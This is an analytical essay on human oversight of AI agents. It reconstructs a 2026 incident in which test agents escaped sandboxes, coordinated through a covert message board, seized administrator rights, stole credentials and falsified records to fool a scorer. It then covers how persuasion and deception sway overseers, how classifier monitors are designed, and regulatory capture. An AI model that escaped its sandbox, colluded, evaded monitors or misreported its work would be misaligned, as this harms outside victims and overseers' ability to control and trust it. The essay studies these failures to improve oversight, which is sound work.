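The main objection to a difficult restart is that it makes people reluctant to stop the system. If a committee takes ten days to approve the restart, a needless halt may cost £500,000 instead of £50,000. The threshold for stopping rises from 1 to 9 per cent, so the overseer should let the agent run in cases where stopping it would previously have been right. Even if she isn't responsible for the company's money, knowing how many colleagues are waiting may make her reluctant to stop it.

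Giving everyone a stop button can lead to many needless stops. If each person in a company of 500 stops the system needlessly once every five years, there will be 100 needless stops a year. At £50,000 each, they cost £5 million a year, as much as the disaster they are meant to prevent. A disgruntled employee could also use the button for sabotage, and an outsider who learned what triggers an alarm could provoke halts at will.

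These objections are much weaker for narrow stops. A company can let anyone hold a single payment or suspend one agent, and let a nearby supervisor lift the stop within minutes, as Toyota does with its line. It can also give a few trained people on every shift the right to halt all of the company's agents on their own. Restarting them should then require the agreement of someone who did not order the halt and has no deadline that depends on the agents' work. That person must be on call and have a fixed time by which to decide. If they miss it, the decision should go to someone more senior while the agents stay off.

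## Why were OpenAI's agents not stopped sooner in the Hugging Face incident?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers, although they were supposed to work in sandboxes without internet access. The test, called ExploitGym, requires a model to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times, first more than six weeks before the break-in. Yet apart from a two-day interruption in early July, the company's cybersecurity tests continued until 19 July.

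The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Days since previous row | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees agents on the internet without permission | – | Seen, but not passed on |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to the test and let it run | 32 | Seen, but misjudged |
| 5 July | Staff take a compromised service offline | 8 | They repair the service and overlook the agents' behaviour |
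| 7 July | Testing resumes | 2 | Restarted too early |
| 11 July | The break-in at Hugging Face begins and lasts until 13 July | 4 | Unseen |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 | OpenAI does not connect it with its own agents |
| 19 July | An alert leads staff to start halting the tests | 3 | Slow to stop |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks new tests and links its agents to the attack | 1 | – |
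| 25 July | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model involved | 5 | Incompletely stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a leftover version of the model | 4 | – |

About 46 days passed between the first sighting and the break-in, and 54 before staff began to halt the tests.

### What a team saw in May

During training in May, agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a service meant only to supply them with software. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using it as a message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.

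That knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, acknowledges that the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI doesn't say which team made the sighting, whom it told, or whether it had the right to stop a training run.

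### The decision of 27 June

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move around the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

People noticed the sign and traced it to its source within the company, but they misjudged how dangerous it was. OpenAI gives no reasons for the decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises its report for containing essentially none of the employees' reasoning (*OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, 2026).

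The agents were probably not stopped sooner because hacking looks normal in a hacking test. An agent that scanned the network while paying invoices would have caused alarm. But the tasks in ExploitGym did not include talking to other agents or leaving the sandbox, so evidence of either should have counted for more than the scanning.

The staff may also have underestimated what was at stake. Suppose that stopping the test would have cost $100,000 in lost work, whether or not the danger was real. If the worst outcome they could imagine was $500,000 of damage to OpenAI's own systems, they should have stopped the test once the chance of that damage reached 20 per cent. If they had considered a break-in at another company that would cost $10 million, the threshold would have been about 1 per cent. The sums are invented, but they show how someone can estimate the chance of harm sensibly and still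 make the wrong decision because they are considering the wrong kind of harm.

OpenAI's staff did stop a misbehaving model in another case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that got around its sandbox restrictions while employees were trying it out. The company withdrew access, built a new monitor and later restored access. That model was in limited, monitored use and plainly acted outside its assigned task, neither of which was true of the agents in ExploitGym.

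It is hard to know whether a halt on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before, and responders did not discover this until 5 July. They might have discovered it sooner if the test had been halted. But halting one test would not have kept the next one from starting, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to tests that began in July.

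### Back online in two days

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and built a new copy. It went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed the following day.

An agent reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the repair. Rebuilding Artifactory had also erased the message board, but the agents had made another by that afternoon.

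OpenAI could not have repaired the flaw that the agents got out through, because nobody had known about it, but it could still have kept the tests off. The staff had closed one way out, but a restart was safe only if the agents would not look for others, and the May sighting suggested that they would.

By then the company had most of the relevant facts, but different people held them. One team had seen the internet access in May, the responders of 27 June knew about the message board, and those of 5 July knew that agents had taken over a service. OpenAI's account suggests that nobody in charge of the July response connected these facts. Even the June finding, only eight days old, had apparently not reached the leaders. Three reviewers cannot independently check a restart if each sees only a third of the evidence.

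### Nine messages a minute

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and some 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, about nine a minute.

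No person could have read all the agents' transcripts, but reading a few would have been enough to reveal the attack. The agents discussed their plans openly, and one wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI already had programs that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. These programs covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests.

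OpenAI runs such tests with fewer safeguards to measure everything a model can do. A filter that refuses hacking requests would lower the model's score, so there is good reason to switch it off. That reason does not justify going without a monitor that only reads and reports, because such a monitor does not affect the score.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why they ended then, but no overseer ended them in response to the attack, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it.

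### From Hugging Face's announcement to the halt

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff discovered the agents' connection to the break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. This was nine days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

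An alert about OpenAI's own systems finally led responders to stop the tests. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began to stop the running tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, the agents had broken into a store of 956 secrets by 14:43, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and one of them created a new administrator account at 16:48.

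OpenAI's current procedure allows half an hour to notify staff and another half-hour to clear an alert. Under that procedure, someone would have had to pause the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had the secrets.

Stopping the model that had led the attack took longer. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. Two days later the company stopped all remaining training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, still handling a little traffic, so the report of 23 July had been wrong for six days. A company can only halt every copy of a model if it knows where they all are, and an up-to-date list of copies would have shortened this part of the shutdown more than faster reactions would have.

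The agents had also left key material from their attack in Artifactory. In a separate test on 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator rights.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, at least five hours before an agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that the attack relied on. Halting the agents then would very probably have prevented the attack.

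This claim calls for caution for two reasons. While reviewing the incident, OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitor better at recognising these kinds of behaviour. If those improvements are in the monitor it now uses, testing that monitor on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. OpenAI also published no false-alarm rate with the claim. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 20,000 agents, staff would have had 200 false alerts to deal with alongside the real ones.

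An earlier test suggests what such a monitor can miss. OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and the new monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI judged all the actions it missed to be minor. In one, the model searched through other people's machines for no good reason, which is similar to the scanning that set off the alert of 27 June.

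Even after a page, people would still have had to decide whether to stop the agents. On 27 June, people were looking at the right test and had a correct account of what the agents were doing, and they let it run.

However, the agents' reasoning was so explicit that a program reading it would almost certainly have caught some of it. A later incident also suggests that OpenAI's detection has improved. On 20 September an agent in a training run was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

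| Incident at OpenAI | From start to detection | From detection to first stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take over Artifactory, 26 June | 9 days | Same day |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the connection | 5½ hours |
| An agent reaches a chatbot, 20 September | 15 minutes | About 2½ hours |

The delay of two and a half hours is well over the limit in OpenAI's own procedure, although in July even a delay that long would have left time to act if the page had come at the time OpenAI gives. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, and reports that OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It was the second such pause in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time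 after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient.

Other companies have had similar failures, though their delays are harder to compare. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public therefore heard about the earliest tests three to four months after they took place, but Anthropic may have noticed the breaches well before it disclosed them.

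Independent assessors may provide better evidence on OpenAI's monitoring. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details.

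### Did OpenAI know?

The first official criticism was that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". It came in a letter of 31 July from the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They noted that Hugging Face's team had already detected and disrupted the attack by the time OpenAI made contact.

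On 9 September, Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue anyway, which he called "reckless". CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he asked the company 16 questions, with answers due by 1 October.

Hawley cited METR's investigation, but it can't settle whether his charge is right. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR mostly looked at 7 to 13 July and did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour. The best support for his charge comes from OpenAI's own report, which says that on-call staff knew on 27 June that agents were using a message board to move around the network, and that the test continued. The report does not show that anyone senior knew this, and OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did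 not. Both accounts can be true, and if they are, the fault lies partly in an organisation where such a decision could be left to whoever was on call.

In a brief reply to Hawley, an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed account, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His statement did not address the June decision. OpenAI's two publications of 26 August differ on how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in the summary it says they "should have".

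Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out of its report the instructions it had given the agents, which might show how clearly it had told them what was off limits. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that would make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such a record would help outsiders judge the agents' conduct, but it would not explain why a member of staff let them carry on.

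### Who may stop a test now

OpenAI plans to reform its decision-making as well as its monitoring. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended) to its existing plan for safety incidents. The protocol will list signs that staff must escalate regardless of their own judgement, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff would have had to escalate what people saw in May and June on both grounds.

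The protocol is also meant to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Staff who receive a severe alert can already end the experiment themselves. For training runs, OpenAI plans to set thresholds for whether to contain a model immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next run.

These changes fit the failures fairly well. A duty to escalate would have taken the June decision away from the on-call staff, and a named person responsible for restarts might have asked on 6 July why the agents had tried to get out. But OpenAI's August report describes much of this as work in progress. It does not specify who will approve a restart, or whether that person will be independent of the researchers waiting for the results.

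David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he left in 2026, thinks the problem is more fundamental than procedure. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) summarises his argument that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, which guarantees more of them. The new list of signs is open to that objection because it draws heavily on what went wrong in July. A responder who sees something that is not on the list will be in roughly the same position as the on-call staff on 27 June, and will do better only if the rule is to stop first when in doubt.

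## How can persuasion, deception or threats sway an overseer?

OpenAI's staff had a largely correct account of what the agents were doing when they made their mistake on 27 June. Other overseers get a false account, or have to deal with somebody who wants a particular answer, such as a supplier who wants his invoice paid or a developer who wants her release approved before the weekend. An AI system may also write messages that make approval more likely, whether or not anyone designed it to.

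Pressure of this kind can take four routes, which break the chain of intervention at different links.

False information makes oversight fail early, because the overseer never sees a sign of danger or judges it using wrong facts. In 1966, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned hospital nurses and ordered an overdose, and nearly all of them set about giving it.

Persuasion changes how an overseer judges the facts without hiding them from her. Professional fundraisers at the British firm AppcoUK, for example, used persuasion to raise £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

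An overseer exhausted by too many requests stops noticing signs that something is wrong. Nurses usually check doctors' orders carefully, often in pairs, but *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* reports that on busy wards they sometimes skip these checks and follow routine. The overload on a ward is unintentional, but someone who wants an approval could deliberately produce the same effect by sending the overseer more requests.

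Threats and bribes keep an overseer from acting on her judgement without changing it. In a survey of nurses reproduced by Jones & Bartlett Learning, a textbook publisher, 36 per cent said they had failed to report at least one medication error because they thought reporting it might harm them personally or professionally. A bribe has the same effect by making it profitable to do nothing.

### Orders from an unknown doctor

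In a 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller who introduced himself as Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each of them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The label gave a daily maximum of 10 milligrams, though the drug was actually a harmless sugar pill. Hospital rules forbade orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and none of the nurses had ever met Dr Smith. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, an online teaching guide, reports that 21 of the 22 began to comply before a hidden observer stopped them.

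About half of the 21 said afterwards that they had not noticed the overdose. The rest assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if anyone refused. One short call could therefore succeed through inattention, misplaced trust or fear of angering the doctor.

The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. The comparison is rough because these were different people with nothing at stake, but it is still a good reason not to rely on what overseers predict they would do.

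Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, when only two of 18 nurses prepared to give an overdose. The caller used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. They were better able than Hofling's nurses to recognise the danger and ask somebody about it. Because the researchers changed all three things at once, we can't tell from their study which mattered most.

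Another set of experiments suggests that the colleagues mattered. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether people would follow orders to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* combines 21 versions of his experiment, with 740 participants. When other people present pressed participants to disobey, 10 per cent obeyed to the end, compared with 46 per cent otherwise.

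Newer studies of hospital staff found rates of obedience between Hofling's and Rank and Jacobson's. In *Errors During Resuscitation* (Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues, 2017), an actor playing a senior doctor gave a wrong order to 48 teams treating a simulated infant. Half the teams followed it, according to Simply Psychology, and they were more likely to do so when the actor behaved more hierarchically.

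In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021), respiratory therapy and paramedic students assisted a supposed senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Of 59 students, 21 did not directly challenge him, although they had practised speaking up in class about two weeks before. Students challenged him more when an actress playing the patient's distressed sister was also in the room, demanding their attention, perhaps because her questions gave them some support. The researchers had expected students to challenge him less when she was there.

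Telling staff that everyone is equal may achieve little. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), most trainee anaesthetists obeyed a supervisor's order to give blood to a patient who had explicitly refused it on religious grounds. Most did not question the order even in teams set up without a hierarchy. Teaching staff how to challenge a supervisor looks more promising. In *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017), trainees who had learned specific ways to do this did better in a simulated emergency than those who had only had general teamwork training.

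### An AI against debaters and fundraisers

An AI agent has no rank in a hospital, but it can try to persuade people with arguments. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, most of them at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, published four experiments that compared how persuasive AI and skilled people are. The experiments involved 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. Half the persuasive chats lasted 14 minutes or more. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

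The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research, and prizes of up to £1,000 gave them good reason to try hard.

| Human persuaders | Shift in listeners' views, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
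| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They gained about one point, which could be chance, and the AI kept its lead. The AI normally sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters needed a minute and a half for about 54. When it was held to a similar length and speed, it lost its lead and did about as well as the coached debaters.

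The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims correlated strongly with how far people changed their minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and listeners who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, listeners could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to one of AppcoUK's canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

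These results do not show that an AI could talk a trained overseer into approving a dangerous action. The listeners were survey participants who had no duty to refuse anything and no logs or bank records to check the AI's claims against. Opinions on public policy are also easier to shift than a judgement about whether an invoice is forged, because policy questions have no single right answer. The AI was most persuasive in long conversations, whereas an overseer spends a few seconds on an approval prompt.

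There is also little reason to assume that overseers are immune. Of the listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only slightly. When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but an overseer may have to decide within minutes, when persuasion is at its strongest. To find out how well overseers resist, researchers would have to run the same kind of experiment on trained overseers with real evidence in front of them.

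### Records that the system can change

METR found that agents in the July incident had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined, apparently in small tests meant to fool an automated scorer, not people. The true share may be higher, because METR could have missed more careful falsifications.

An overseer who reads only the system's own account can catch mistakes that appear in it, but a false account may show none. Suppose a payment agent pays 121 invoices but lists only 120 in its ledger. An overseer who sees only the ledger will miss the hidden payment, however alert she is. She might even be more confident than a careless colleague because she has read every line.

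The bank's own list would show the extra payment. A record is independent in this sense only if someone or something other than the agent writes it and the agent has no permission to alter it. A separate copy of the agent's ledger is not enough, since it only preserves what the agent wrote. The permissions also need checking, because in July OpenAI's agents got hold of credentials for the tool that was monitoring them.

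Independent records cost money to keep, and somebody has to compare them with what the agent reported. The comparison will produce false alarms, for instance when a payment made just before midnight appears on the next day's list. A bank record can prove that a payment happened and where the money went, but not that the company owed it.

### Judging the action without the explanation

Withholding an agent's arguments from the reviewer removes some of the pressure. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes about those actions so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, such as by claiming that the user had already agreed.

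Anthropic tested which inputs the classifier should receive. When it also received the agent's messages and the output of its tools, it did worse on a set of real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs to see the user's request but not the agent's argument for its action.

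The classifier lacks some of the agent's context. If an agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against instructions that an outsider has hidden in a file or web page.

A company could give a human reviewer the same protection by first showing her only the request, the action and its effects. She would record a provisional decision before reading the agent's explanation. If the explanation changed her mind, the company would have a record and could check later whether such changes improved decisions. This takes longer than reading everything together, and sometimes the explanation contains the one fact that makes a strange action sensible.

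Limiting explanations to about 50 words should also help, judging by the experiments with the slower AI. It would not make the agent's messages harmless, since that AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater. A short limit could also leave no room for a necessary warning.

### Call-backs, strangers and time

A call-back check guards against false identity. The overseer ends the conversation and contacts the supposed sender through a number or address she already has. A nurse who had looked up Dr Smith in the hospital's directory could have checked whether he worked there. Agents need an equivalent check when they pass work to one another. An instruction from the agent that started a helper agent looks to the helper like an order from the user. Anthropic's classifier therefore reviews the task before the helper receives it, while it is still possible to see who chose the task.

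At six minutes each, 20 call-backs a day would take up a quarter of an eight-hour shift, so a company would probably reserve them for new bank details, unusual payments and requests to lift a halt. They also confirm only who gave an order, not whether the order is right. Stanford Health Care's *Patient Safety Lessons Learned* describes a nurse who repeated a doctor's spoken order back to him, as she should, but did not question the dose, which was ten times the normal amount. The patient's blood pressure rose sharply, but there was no lasting harm.

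A company can make its reviewers harder to threaten or bribe by assigning each request to one of them at random and hiding the reviewer's identity from the requester. If a supplier has bribed one of ten reviewers, his forged invoice has a one in ten chance of reaching her. But if he can resubmit it after every refusal, and the company assigns it at random each time, the chance that it reaches her within ten attempts is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A repeated request should therefore return to the reviewer who refused it, with the earlier refusal attached. Claude Code's limit on refused actions similarly stops an agent from pressing on until something gets through.

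Anonymity has drawbacks. A reviewer picked at random may not know the agent's history, and a supplier with a genuine invoice cannot explain it to her. The company must also keep her name on file for auditors, or she could approve anything without having to answer for it. Anonymity also doesn't protect her from pressure by her employer, which knows who she is.

Protected time is a fixed period in which the action waits and nobody may press the overseer for an answer. In Hofling's study, Dr Smith said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form in ten minutes. Hofling did not compare hurried calls with unhurried ones, so we can't tell from his study whether the hurry made a difference. Hackenburg and colleagues' slower AI was less persuasive, but it also wrote less, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of time either. The main argument for protected time is that it lets the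 overseer read the bank's records, call back and ask a colleague, all of which take several minutes.

Waiting can cause harm when the emergency is real, as in some hospital cases. One answer is to let a second person, whom the requester did not choose, confirm the emergency and shorten the wait. The delay should apply only to approvals and restarts, never to a halt.

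## How do organisations come to control the people meant to stop them?

An employer can influence a reviewer much more easily than an outsider can. A supplier who wants a forged invoice paid has to find the reviewer and win her over, but her employer already sets her pay and decides what she sees and whom she works with. It also has a motive, because it usually loses money when she stops something. It can shape her decisions for years without ever giving her an improper order.

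### What counts as capture

Economists first studied this problem in government agencies that regulate industries. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

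This became known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase. His critics object that he inferred too much from who gained from regulation. A rule can benefit an industry by accident, or because it benefits everyone.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore set a higher standard of proof. They speak of capture only if an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, and does so intentionally. Anyone who alleges it should:

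1. say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for others to dispute
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
3. show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator does not prove that it did so. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that supervised the railways. He expected its members to grow more sympathetic to the railways over time. Meanwhile, he wrote, the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, even though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Writers have often cited this letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records what Olney predicted.

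They also think most capture is partial. A partly captured agency may still do more good than harm, so evidence of capture is a reason to reform the agency before considering abolishing it.

Their standard suits an accusation against a company. Someone designing an overseer's job needs a broader definition of capture, because an overseer who serves the people she oversees does the same damage whether or not anyone intended her to.

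### Money, information, outlook and career

An auditor who depends on a client for income can lose that income by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

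An organisation can control its overseers without paying them if they depend on it for information. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, observes that financial firms know more than their regulators, so regulators can't do their work without close contact with the firms' staff. Similarly, an overseer who learns about an AI system only from its developers can object only to what they show her.

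Overseers can also come to share the outlook of the people they oversee, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. According to ProMarket, he argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people who seem to belong to their group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that this is hard to prove because a regulatory decision usually has several possible causes. For example, an overseer who socialises with developers may agree with them because their argument is good. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a review of 39 studies, proposes 33 kinds of behaviour that researchers could look for.

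The evidence about careers is better. American patent examiners decide which inventions receive legal protection, and many leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at law firms that file patent applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers. They were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as those employers, where they might have hoped to work. Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that they were weaker.

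The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners could hardly have produced these results by choosing easy applications, because the patent office assigns applications within each specialism more or less at random. The favouritism could arise without a secret bargain, since an examiner might just avoid annoying a firm she hoped to join.

Tabakovic and Wollmann don't conclude that governments should forbid such moves. A ban might discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. They also cite studies of bank examiners that found no sign of capture. Still, a safety evaluator who hopes to work for the AI laboratory she is evaluating is in much the same position as the patent examiners.

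### What a stop costs the person who orders it

In the earlier example, where a needless stop cost £50,000 and a miss £5 million, an overseer should stop the system once the chance of danger, p, passes about 1 per cent. But those are the company's losses, and the overseer has costs of her own. A needless stop may bring her angry colleagues and a poor appraisal, and a miss may bring her a reprimand. If these cost her f and m, and she considers nothing else, she stops the system only when

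p > f / (f + m)

If wrongly stopping the system and wrongly letting it run are equally bad for the overseer, she stops it only when the chance of danger is above 50 per cent. When the chance is between 1 and 50 per cent, she lets it run although she should stop it. If one alarm in six is genuine, as in the earlier example of Claude Code's classifier, she ignores them all.

The overseer's expected penalty for a miss may be smaller than it seems, because a needless stop is easily traced to her, while a miss can stay hidden for months or look like nobody's fault. Suppose the penalty for a miss is ten times that for a needless stop, but only one miss in ten is ever traced to her. The expected penalties are then equal again, so she still waits until danger is more likely than not.

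Most overseers also care about the harm itself. Suppose each mistake costs an overseer the equivalent of £20,000 and she gives the company's losses a tenth of the weight of her own. A needless stop then counts as £25,000 and a miss as £520,000, which lowers her threshold to 4.6 per cent. If she gives the company's losses a hundredth of the weight, the threshold is 23 per cent. A reasonably conscientious overseer therefore comes fairly close to the right decision, at least when she can picture the damage. She may give less weight to losses that fall on strangers.

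An organisation can come to control its overseers without anyone acting in bad faith. If the last person who delayed a release suffered for it, an overseer who remembers this can become reluctant to delay another.

An organisation could lower her threshold for stopping the system by punishing misses more severely. But if she weighed only the consequences for herself, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad for her as a needless stop to bring the threshold down to 1 per cent. If a needless stop means one unpleasant week, a miss would have to mean almost two unpleasant years, and she would have a strong reason to conceal it. Making needless stops less unpleasant for her is more practical. Her manager can thank her for a stop that proves unnecessary, and somebody outside the delayed project can write her appraisal.

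### Challenger and the burden of proof

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the rubber rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly, and did not want to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius).

Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that NASA had found this recommendation unacceptable and asked for more data showing that temperature itself could make the problem worse. He said the existing data were inconclusive but pointed in the wrong direction, and that the launch would be far outside the company's experience.

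Thiokol's managers then withdrew to talk among themselves. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, describes the discussion in an account published by the Online Ethics Center. The executive Jerry Mason told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four senior executives voted to launch, and the engineers had no vote. NASA accepted the new recommendation without probing it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

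NASA was Thiokol's customer, so the executives had a commercial reason to give the answer it wanted. NASA's request for more data also reversed the burden of proof. The engineers could show that the launch might be dangerous but could not prove it would be. With seven lives at risk, a modest chance of disaster should have been enough reason to wait for warmer weather.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a less sinister explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Shuttles had repeatedly returned safely with damaged O-rings, and over the years both engineers and managers came to see the damage as normal rather than as a warning. On her account, the managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

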